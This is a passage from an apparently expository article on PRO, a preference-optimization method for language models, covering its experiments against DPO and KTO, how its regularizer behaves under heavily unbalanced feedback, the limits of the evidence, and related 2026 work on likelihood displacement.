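In one of their two main set-ups, Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless conversations and compared PRO with DPO and with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from responses marked desirable or undesirable and uses a loss modelled on prospect theory. They tracked response length as well as win rate. Length is useful to track because a policy that drifts into unusually long or short text may be moving probability to responses nobody labelled, and because an automated judge can mistake length for quality.

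The other set-up was Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, whose scores can serve as pairs, binary labels or ratings. Guo and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed existing methods on all three types of feedback.

The most informative test of the regularizer uses very unbalanced binary feedback, with the desired responses cut to 1%. Nearly every label then marks a response to avoid, so the preference term consists almost entirely of downward pushes. Raising $\alpha$ from 2.5 to 17.5 brought PRO's win rate to 57.21%. The direction fits the example above, where a response with only a negative label needs a heavier regularizer than a pair does. A value of $\alpha$ that works on balanced data may therefore be far too small when the mix of labels changes, and finding the right one takes a separate search.

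These results support PRO as a training method more than they support the theorems. The 1% test used the binary version, to which Theorem 4.3 doesn't apply, and every run used the shortcut for the hyper response. A win rate cannot show whether a minimum exists. Testing that would require a much longer run to see whether the preference gap levels off near its predicted value. The win rates came from an automated judge, and both models are from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters.

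### Publication and later work

Guo and colleagues posted the first version in May 2025 and a revision in December, and the peer-reviewed paper appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2025. There seem to be no independent replications, so the comparison with DPO and KTO depends on one group's runs and tuning.

*Surgical Post-Training* (2026), which trains models for reasoning, still finds the problem. Late in DPO training, the implicit reward of preferred responses stops growing steadily while that of rejected responses drops sharply. The paper concludes that relative ranking is the wrong objective when answers are simply right or wrong. PRO would partly address this, since it keeps pulling a preferred response that has sunk back towards the group. But it also pulls a preferred response back down once it has gained more than its target. A finite optimum is therefore a drawback for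 a correct proof or sum, whose probability one would want to keep rising.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which surveys remedies for displacement, cites work by Yuan's group on gradient entanglement. In gradient entanglement, the updates to the preferred and rejected responses are coupled, which causes unwanted changes in likelihood even while preference accuracy improves. PRO loosens this coupling in the loss, because after the first step its pushes on the two responses need not be equal and opposite, but the responses are still coupled through shared weights.
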